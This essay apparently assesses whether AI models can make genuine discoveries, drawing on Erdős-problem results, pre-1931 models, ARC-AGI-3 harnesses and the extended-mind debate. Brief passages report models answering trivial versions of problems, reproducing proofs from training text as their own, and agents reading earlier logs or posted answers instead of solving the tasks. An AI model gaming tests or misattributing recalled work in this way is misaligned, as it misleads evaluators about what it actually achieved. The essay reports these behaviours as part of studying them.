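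The thesis makes one claim about where models get their information and another about what they can't do. The first is hard to dispute, but the second doesn't follow from it. A mathematician also gets nearly everything she knows from other people, and nobody concludes that she can only store and repeat it. The argument about averages assumes that training makes a model reproduce the distribution of human text, but Shalizi himself notes that developers can deliberately aim for a different one. They now do so on a large scale by rewarding models for correct solutions, whether or not anyone has ever written those solutions down.

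A commenter on Farrell's announcement of the article (2025) complained that it draws comparisons to older technologies but gives no evidence. That is a little harsh on a short policy article, but we can't tell from a resemblance to markets whether a model will solve an open problem.

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, including Henrich and Griffiths, offer a more developed alternative in *Machine Culture*. They agree that language models transmit culture, but argue that machines have begun to generate it as well, citing Go programs whose moves human players later studied and built on. They also expect a model's very broad knowledge to produce combinations that no person would have thought of. The two camps are closer on this point than their language suggests, since Farrell and colleagues also hope that models will reveal unexpected connections between human perspectives.

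### Tests of imitation and innovation

Farrell and colleagues write that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". They cite Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik, who had compared imitation and innovation in children, adults and language models. In one of their experiments, the task was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. Most people and most texts associate a ruler with a compass, but only the teapot helps with this task. In a separate question, they asked which object goes best with the compass, and there the ruler is the right answer.

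Children aged three to seven and adults did well both at matching objects that go together and at solving the practical problems. On the practical problems, the children chose the useful object about 85% of the time and the adults about 95%. The language models did fairly well at matching, but their success on the practical problems ranged from 8% for the worst to 75% for the best. All the models had been trained on plenty of text about teapots, so their training text alone can't explain this range. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may have been trained on text about the experiment.

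Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik also discussed experiments with a box that lights up when the right blocks, called blickets, are on it. Depending on the rule, lighting the box takes either one blicket or two together. Young children who play with the box are good at working out which rule applies, but the language models of the time were poor at it, even with written descriptions of the evidence.

In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues made a text version of this game in which agents chose their own experiments. The models usually recognised the one-blicket rule but often missed the two-blicket rule, even when the evidence favoured it. Human adults have the same bias. The researchers reduced the models' bias by making the model list many hypotheses and cross off those the evidence had ruled out. At least part of the failure therefore came from how the models approached the task.

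Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?"), reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave an orbital-mechanics model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from the data, but instead of finding the law of gravity, it arrived at a different wrong law for each system. The case shows that a network can pick up patterns in orbits without finding the simple rule behind them. It is weaker evidence about general models, whose training data includes Newton's work and which can write down and test an equation.

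Access to human knowledge makes general models difficult to test for innovation. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) built simulated worlds with hidden rules that agents have to discover by experiment. In early runs, agents that could see old logs sometimes looked through previous attempts instead of working out the rules themselves. Scientists sensibly check earlier work too, but an experimenter who wants to measure discovery has to block access to it before the test.

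### Discoveries made of known parts

A result can consist entirely of published knowledge and still be new to everyone. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. His best-known example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels tighten in the cold and the fingers turn white and numb. Some medical papers reported that patients with Raynaud's tended to have thick blood and platelets that clumped easily. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other.

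Swanson read both sets of papers and proposed fish oil as a treatment, without doing any laboratory work. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that fish oil helped patients with the primary form of the syndrome, but not those whose symptoms came from another disease.

Sometimes one paper shows that A affects B, another shows that B affects C, and nobody has noticed that A might affect C. Such connections are hard to find because a million papers form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them worthless. A model that learned both findings in training can connect them without anyone choosing the two papers for it. The explanation that AI's advantage comes from its resources is strongest for this kind of discovery, although the model still has to recognise which of the many possible connections is worth pursuing.

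Swanson's reading made the treatment plausible, but doctors needed a trial to find out whether it worked. In mathematics, a chain of valid steps from known theorems to a new result is already a proof, so a system that finds one doesn't need an experiment to confirm it. This is probably one reason AI has made discoveries from existing knowledge so quickly in that field.

The philosopher Margaret Boden drew another distinction that helps here. An idea is psychologically new if the person who has it never had it before, and historically new if nobody had. A schoolgirl who works out Pythagoras's theorem for herself has done something impressive even though she is 2,500 years late. Applied to AI systems, the distinction gives four cases:

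| What the system does | New to the system? | New to humanity? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a published proof | No, it read the proof | No |
| Works out a proof that is already in print | Yes, unless the proof was in its training text | No |
| Joins published results that nobody had joined | Yes | Yes |
| Introduces an idea found in no text | Yes | Yes |

Working out a published proof can be better evidence of reasoning than making an easy combination of ideas that is historically new. But it is hard to tell whether a model worked out the proof or recalled it. A person usually remembers whether she has seen a proof before, while a model can reproduce one from training without any record of where it came from. Someone with access to both the model and its training text can trace outputs back to their sources, as Farrell and Shalizi point out, but outsiders rarely have that access.

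### What happened with the Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online database of Erdős problems and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems on the list. The executive deleted the post after Bloom replied that "open" only meant that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't seen.

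The episode was embarrassing, but the searches were useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) includes an account by the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who report that 685 of the 1,105 problems were open at the end of that month. Although GPT-5 had produced nothing new in Boden's terms, it had located published solutions to ten problems that the database didn't mark as solved, and partial progress on ten others. Sawhney and Sellke note that mathematicians had wasted much effort on problems that somebody had already solved.

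By January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was writing its own proofs, and Harmonic's Aristotle system was translating them into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes these problems as low-hanging fruit. Number 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Number 728 was open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve it. A proof checker can't distinguish between the two cases, because a valid proof need not be new.

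The most systematic count comes from *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), a study of the same database by Tony Feng, Trieu Trinh and colleagues. They ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems marked as open, had it screen its own answers, and gave those that passed to human experts. The experts graded 200 candidate solutions and found 63 technically correct, but 50 of these answered a trivial or unintended version of the question. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that eight of the remaining 13 already had solutions in the literature and five seemed to be new. Gemini found some of the eight in existing papers and worked out others itself, which people later found in print.

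Gemini found something apparently new for five problems in 700, or 0.7%. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training text and presents it as its own, and nobody can rule this out completely even for the five.

In May 2026, an internal general-purpose reasoning model at OpenAI found a counterexample to a conjecture by Erdős. He had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) mentions a shorter version of the counterexample that people have verified. Obscurity can't explain the result, because the problem is one of the best known in its field and many mathematicians had worked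 on it over 80 years.

Mullainathan, whose planetary test had gone badly for AI, called the disproof a real conceptual advance, according to Zhang. He thought the model had introduced some new, small-scale abstractions and had not reached the result by brute force. But he added that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature, and he saw nothing like Einstein's leaps. On this reading, the disproof falls somewhere between the last two rows of the table. It counts against the view that models only retrieve what is already known, but it also shows how much even a strong result can depend on earlier human work.

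AI models went from finding papers to refuting a famous conjecture in about seven months. The mathematical literature hardly changed in that time, so its growth is a poor explanation for the improvement. Bigger search budgets and better harnesses may explain part of it. The problems were also not a fair sample, since people chose them differently each time.

### Models that have never heard of Einstein

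Researchers can properly separate a model's knowledge from its ability to discover by training it only on texts from before a discovery and then asking it to make that discovery. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model with a 1911 cutoff and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar proposal for known scientific breakthroughs in general.

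A modern model can easily be told to forget what it learned after a given date. A typical prompt, reproduced in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of some year and that it must assume it never learned anything later. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that such instructions don't reliably remove the later knowledge, especially when its link to the question is indirect. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms. This makes recall harder, but a model may still recognise a familiar problem.

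Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch. The largest by April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, or weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie described a 2026 in which steamships cross from London to New York in ten days, and called a second world war unlikely, although it mentioned tensions between China and Japan.

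Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. The twin did better on standard tests. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. The researchers suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from poor scans of old books and differences in subject matter.

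They then asked models trained without any computer programs to write Python, with a few example programs in the prompt. Given 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some, and larger models did slightly better. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a modest success, but it requires some idea of what it means to undo an operation, and the model could not have learned how to do that in Python from its training text.

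For physics, the main attempt is Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla asked the model to explain observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to Zhang, it once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which comes close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a person in an elevator that had helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books without identifying how the phenomena were related.

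Even the good answer is hard to interpret, because later knowledge leaks into the training text. Library catalogues contain wrong dates, and a book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960. Talkie contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to the card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, one of Hla's models, the standard version includes some data from after 1900. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* had further training on physics texts from before 1905. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests its model, TypewriterLM, for leaks with questions about 2,344 dated events, many of them after the cutoff. Correct answers about those later events suggest contamination.

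Even small leaks of answers into a model's training matter, because discoveries are rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model could make a discovery itself and a 10% chance that a document in its training text contains the answer. If the model then answers correctly, a leak is about five times as likely an explanation as a discovery. Modern models used in the later stages of training can also leak information. For example, Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it.

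Failure is also hard to interpret, because these models are weak. The Hla model with the strict 1900 cutoff has 3.3 billion parameters, and talkie's training text is less than a hundredth the size of Qwen3's. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the ones that solve open problems today. An earlier cutoff makes the test cleaner but leaves less text to train on, which makes the model weaker.

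Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the writer Adam Mastroianni, who imagined asking a super-smart AI in ancient Greece how to land on the moon and being told that the moon is a god. Such an AI might give that answer, but most ancient Greeks would have given it too.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, divides reasoning into deduction, which applies rules; induction, which generalises from many cases; and abduction, which proposes an explanation for something puzzling. He accepts that language models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also thinks the models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does in a diagnosis, and could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. But he thinks they can't invent assumptions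 for which no text provides a pattern.

Zahavy's main evidence is that Einstein had almost no data. Newton's theory worked extremely well, and astronomers had attributed a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit to an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. A system that learns only by reducing its prediction errors would probably have added the planet too. Einstein started by imagining what a person in free fall would feel, and Zahavy concludes that machines need a simulated physical world to carry out such thought experiments.

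This is a good argument against relying on prediction errors alone. But anyone can describe the falling person in a sentence or two, so it isn't clear why a system that reasons in words could never think of him. Hassabis's test is also a strange minimum standard for reasoning, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it.

Current models can take a version of the test without retraining. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, suggested trying models on recent discoveries that they can't yet know about. A problem that was still open when training ended serves the same purpose, and the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture would count as a pass. But Erdős had already asked the question. Although AutoMath, the software that found the proof that R(B₈,B₁₀) = 37, searches for its own problems, it chooses them from those already open. In 1911 general relativity wasn't on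 any list of open problems, and somebody first had to notice that gravity needed a new explanation.

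## Tools and harnesses

Einstein filled notebooks with calculations while working out general relativity, and he relied on his friend Marcel Grossmann for some of the mathematics. A language model has no notebook or colleague unless its harness supplies them. A model with fixed weights retains nothing between calls, so the software around it has to send back anything it needs from earlier ones.

### One game, step by step

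Suppose a model is playing one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, a maze with guards. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, describe a harness that is simple enough to follow all the way through:

1. The harness sends the model about 30 lines of instructions, a description of its tools, and the current board as a grid of 64 by 64 characters.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a request, for example to search a log file for every move that changed the score.
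3. The harness runs that search on an ordinary computer while the model waits.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model can ask for another tool or choose up to 20 moves.
5. The game carries out the moves. The harness records each one in the log, together with the model's plan and the resulting board.
6. When the conversation gets too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary (this is compaction). The log stays complete.
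7. The model can check whether it has understood the rules. In another game, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program that replayed the recorded moves in its own simulation, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and corrected a rule that didn't fit.
8. If the model fails the level, it tries again and can consult the log of the failed attempt.

The log matters because the boards take up so much context. Each board has 4,096 characters, at roughly one token per character, so a 500-move game produces about two million tokens of boards. By default, the harness starts compacting at 244,000 tokens, which is enough for fewer than 60 boards.

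Python lets the model calculate exactly. A model that plans a 50-move route in words can easily lose track of a wall, whereas a short search program can try every route without error. Comparing predicted boards with real ones gives the model feedback. Many other harnesses add web search for facts that the model never learned or recalls incorrectly.

Fox and colleagues measured some of these parts separately by running GPT-5.5 on the 25 public games:

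| What the agent had | Score |
|---|---|
| The full log, which it could only read | 23.1% |
| The log and text search | 27.2% |
| The log, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| The log and all tools, including writing files | 41.2% |
| All tools but no log | 24.0% |

A complete log alone helped the agent about as much as good tools alone, and the agent did much better with both, so the two interact. The log's benefit also varied by game. In one game where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, the agent scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In games where the current board shows nearly everything that matters, the log added little.

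Memory can also help across attempts. NetHack is an old dungeon game in which death is permanent, and a single game can take more than 10,000 moves. Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.6 play five games in a row in the same dungeon. The log made only a modest difference in the first game, when there were no earlier games to learn from. After five games, the average best score was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

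Tools usually make a smaller difference on exam questions. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam of 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with web search and code. That gain of about 8 points is close to what Claude Opus 4.5 gained from Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro. Success in a long game with hidden rules depends much more on remembering what has already happened.

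### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize ran both tests itself on the same semi-private games. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize leaves code execution and web search off by default and promises to declare any exception, so the gap seems to come from memory rather than tools.

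The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The model selects which notes to carry forward from one move to the next, but it loses the private reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations.

OpenAI had already complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model had to work out the game afresh at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is at most 42 boards. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%,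 with a sixth of the output tokens.

ARC Prize published results for Astra at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
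| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter. Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with private reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

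TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes the table's top row. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness, and TNW concludes that the scaffolding beat the reasoning. But with private reasoning off, the adapter should have had almost none to preserve, so most of the jump from 35.2% to 96.7% presumably came from better handling of the long conversation. The table doesn't show the two features' effects separately.

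ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure for comparing models from different developers. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should solve the games under the Standard conditions. In its view, the Provider Adapter separately measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI argues that developers train their models to work with those features and sell them together, so a test without the features partly measures the test's own settings.

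Critics objected mainly to how people used the higher number. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that the Provider Adapter is proprietary and closed to rivals, while TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both may be right, since anyone can pay to use these features with OpenAI's models, but Google can't attach them to Gemini.

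Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested, in a statement that OpenAI published at launch. Nobody at ARC Prize attributed its success entirely to the harness. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed too. He has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra's notes contained something like them, in a compact algebra that recorded where objects were and which moves to make next. He added that nobody yet knows how robust this ability is, and that success on these games doesn't prove AGI.

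### The same model in a coding harness

GPT-5.6 Sol went much further on the public games once it could write code. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, ran it in OpenAI's Codex harness:

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, conversation compacted | 38.3% |
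| Codex, with a simulator checked against past moves | about 99% |

OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on these games, so Sol looks far worse or far better than an ordinary person depending on the harness. The last row isn't perfectly comparable to the others, because Rodionov allowed up to 1,500 moves per level, while the official rules stop a model after five times the human baseline. Sol also came out after the public games, so its training may have included material about them.

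Rodionov mainly wanted to know which parts of the harness mattered. The simplest version asked the agent to describe the game's rules in words. The next required a working simulator in code, another added reminders to simplify the simulator, and the fullest supplied programs that checked it against every recorded move. All four versions gave the agent Python, so it could write quick scripts even in the simplest one.

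With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the fullest version always performed best, sometimes narrowly, but it used far more resources. Requiring a simulator without the checks made GPT-5.5 perform worse. Using a better model or more reasoning effort often mattered more than the choice of version. At maximum effort, Sol completed every level even with the simplest version, using 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. The agent in Rodionov's earlier *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) also improved from 41% to 58% when GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 in the same harness. Good tools helped a lot, but a more capable model needed less instruction in using them.

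Anthropic's models show gains of a similar size. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with it, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The vendor reported this figure itself, presumably for the public games, since outsiders can't run the others. TNW mentions an Nvidia harness in which the same model cleared every level.

### Who supplied the strategy

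The meaning of a high score in a harness depends on what the harness contains. In the extreme case, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. All the credit for that score belongs to the people who found the solutions stored in the harness.

A harness can also contain a human strategy without containing answers. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on a variant of one other game but left it at 0% on a different game. The strategy evidently suited some games and not others, so the 97% partly measures how well the researchers guessed what the games would require.

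The Provider Adapter contains nothing about games, and OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT for legal questions as well as puzzles. PRO-LONG is nearly as general, because it records everything and lets the model decide what to look for. With GPT-5.5, PRO-LONG scored 41.2% and Rodionov's earlier harness scored 45.1%, both under a limit of 500 moves. Rodionov's harness had a prompt of about 600 lines on how to build and maintain a simulator, and it used nearly six times as many tokens as PRO-LONG. Apparently, the model could work out most of what was in that prompt without being given it.

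Models also write their own tools. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the model began the maze game by writing a program to find routes. Later it wrote a second for combat, a third for moving patrols of guards it hadn't been told to expect, and a fourth that compared its predictions with the real board. Some systems keep such work for later use. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes Continual Harness, which stores prompts, memories, working programs and instructions for helper agents in versions that it can revise.

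When a model writes its own tools, its contribution is hard to separate from the harness's. In an ablation, removing Astra's patrol program would probably lower the score, and the loss would count as the tool's contribution. But the model wrote that program, and a weaker model in the same sandbox might not have. The harness provided only Python and somewhere to save files. The boundary between harness and model also shifts over time. Users first prompted models to write out their working, and developers later trained models such as o1 to do it without being asked.

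### Journals and message boards

Agents can also share what they write down. In *AI Agents with Human-Like Collaborative Tools*, Reed, Sugimura and Zangari (2025) gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4 a searchable journal and a Twitter-style message board. The agents worked through 34 Python exercises and could use the tools as they liked. A second group then did the same exercises with access to what the first had written.

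Nearly all the agents solved nearly all the exercises with or without these tools, so the experiment mostly measured cost. Across all the exercises, journals with earlier entries saved 8 to 9%, while having both tools usually cost more than having neither. On the hardest exercises, the best arrangements saved about 40%. However, Reed and colleagues defined "hard" exercises as those that were expensive for the agents without tools, then measured savings against those same agents. Some of these exercises will have been expensive by chance, so part of the saving would have appeared even if the tools did nothing. When they repeated the runs a month later, after changes to Anthropic's service, they reported savings of 2 to 20% on hard exercises.

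The agents wrote 1,142 journal entries and read only 122. On hard exercises, Sonnet 4 cost 31% less with a journal that started empty. If that saving is real, it came from writing entries, because the model read none. One agent was stuck on prices that were off by a penny, wrote an entry explaining how rounding errors arise, and then fixed the program at half the usual cost. People often notice a mistake while explaining a problem, and programmers recommend explaining bugs, even if only to a rubber duck.

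Reading the message board also helped. An agent working on a logic puzzle searched the board for "zebra" and found a post that gave the answer. Reusing an answer is a sensible way to save money on a repeated task, but we learn little from this example about whether shared notes help agents solve something new.

### Can a harness be part of a mind?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked a similar question about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything important in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address there and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. Under their parity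 principle, something outside the head is part of thinking if it does a job we would count as thinking inside the head.

"The Extended Mind" counts Otto's notebook as part of his mind because it is always with him, he can consult it easily, he trusts it without checking, and he endorsed the entries when he wrote them. The claim therefore doesn't extend to every library a person reads in. An agent's own notes meet these conditions fairly well, but a web search meets them poorly because the agent has to find the page and decide whether to believe it.

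In ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, Astra is like Otto, because it has to rely on what it chose to write down. In the Provider Adapter, it is more like Inga, because it still has what it was thinking a moment ago. Human testers were like Inga too. So although Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness is the right figure for comparing it with other models, I would argue that its 99.9% in the Provider Adapter is closer to a fair comparison with people.

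The gap between the two scores also supports a main objection to Clark and Chalmers. Robert Rupert argued that notebooks and memories work too differently to be the same kind of thing. Human memories interfere with one another, for example, and people remember things better when they worked them out themselves. On his view, Otto is a person who uses a notebook skilfully, and his mind stays within his body. Astra's notes were likewise a poor substitute for keeping the whole conversation.

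Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that being connected to a thinking process doesn't make something part of it. They added that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people agreed on what they mean, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. The second point is hard to apply here, because many sceptics say that everything a language model writes also has meaning only because of people. It therefore doesn't distinguish the model from its harness.

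For a model, the line between thinker and equipment is blurry. Even the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves survives only because software stores it and sends it back. With nothing but its weights, a model would forget each answer as soon as it gave it, so it seems reasonable to count at least basic memory as part of the AI system. But this definition doesn't tell us how much each part contributes. People who agree on every result can still describe Astra's extra 37 points as better thinking or better equipment, depending on whether they count the harness as part of the system.

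Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), which considers how AI affects human minds. He argues that people have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains and other resources, so using AI continues an old habit. He also thinks people will have to get better at judging when to trust AI's output.

### People with the same tools

If a harness counts towards an AI system's ability, people should be allowed notebooks and computers too. ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and ARC Prize warns that Astra's results in PRO-LONG therefore reflect the model and its tools together. We can't tell from ARC Prize's human data how much such tools would have helped the testers.

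Studies of simpler tools provide some evidence that people gain from tools, and gain more once they have learned to use them. Clark and Chalmers cite a study of Tetris by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, in which players took about 300 milliseconds to rotate a falling shape by 90 degrees with a button, including the time to choose the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate it in their heads. Players used the button partly to find out where a shape would fit. Aimee Ellington's 2003 review of 54 studies found that calculators improved students' problem-solving when both lessons and tests included them.

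Neither study shows that people would gain as much as an agent does. Python is useless to a tester who can't program, and even a good programmer would struggle to write a route finder, a combat model and a patrol simulator in the 30 minutes testers had for each game. An agent can write all of them quickly, so it benefits more from the same sandbox. With no time limit, programmers might improve a great deal, because the score counts only moves and they could test every plan in a simulation first. ARC Prize could test this by giving half of a group of programmers a laptop and a day for each game.

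## Differences between models that equal resources do not explain

Researchers can also give several models the same budget, documents and harness and see which ones do better. If AI's advantage came only from its resources, the models should all score about the same.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, ran this test on unsolved mathematics problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. A human who settled any of them could expect to publish in a high-level journal.

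Five models each made one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with at most $300 and 72 hours per attempt. All five used the same harness, which gave them Python, computer algebra, helper agents and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access. Only a proof or disproof that passed a Lean checker counted. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

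The budgets weren't quite equal. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness priced Astra's tokens at Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a third that cost $405. At those prices, $300 bought Sol about twice as many tokens as it bought Astra.

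A score of two against zero is weak evidence by itself that one model is better. If all the problems were equally hard, a model with a 3% chance of solving each one would still score zero out of 68 about one time in eight. If the five models were equally good and solved two problems between them, the same model would solve both about one time in five.

The repeat runs are much stronger evidence. Epoch AI ran Astra five more times on problem 74 and three more times on problem 126, the two it had already solved, and it succeeded every time for less than $300 per run. The other four models had made a total of eight attempts at these two problems and failed every time. If all 16 attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the probability that all eight successes would be Astra's is 1 in 12,870. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the repeat runs varied the agent's configuration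 and allowed larger budgets. The results are also weak evidence about any one rival. Sol had only two attempts, and a model with a 50% chance on each would fail both a quarter of the time.

Problem 74 is about colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some infinite networks need infinitely many colours even though removing very few links makes each finite piece two-colourable. Astra proved that three colours are enough if the number of removed links grows slowly enough with the size of the piece. The argument is elementary. Astra's six solutions appear to contain three distinct arguments, so it didn't just repeat one lucky idea.

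Part of Astra's lead may come from skill at writing Lean. A model can have a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite.

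More search helped Astra. Across all of Epoch AI's attempts, some with larger budgets, it solved five of the 68 conjectures, including one that Erdős posed in 1931. These attempts cost over $220,000, roughly eleven times the $20,000 or so spent on the original run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. Epoch AI also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, two to five on each, and all of them failed. Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release, but OpenAI chose its own model and conditions, so we can't conclude from the higher count which model is better.

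Announced discoveries can exaggerate the differences between models because developers don't all try the same problems. In August OpenAI credited Astra with ten major results, including a proof that non-sofic groups exist. These are infinite groups that permutations of finite sets can't approximate. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a commentator who reports that Sol and Fable have since proved this too, in their ordinary chat interfaces. Astra may have been ahead partly because OpenAI posed the problem first. The Erdős test avoids this bias because every model got the same questions.

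### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much more dramatically over a few months in 2026. These are the results on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's official harness, now called the Standard harness:

| Model | Score | Known differences in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Tested with the old prompt |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Tested with the old prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | First model tested with the new prompt |
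| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Tested only at high effort |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | Cost about $41,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | Cost about $26,000 |

The harness changed slightly between tests. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only a move, so they carried no reasoning forward. ARC Prize changed the prompt to make clear that any text in their replies would be kept. It didn't retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000, so GPT-5.5's score is probably too low.

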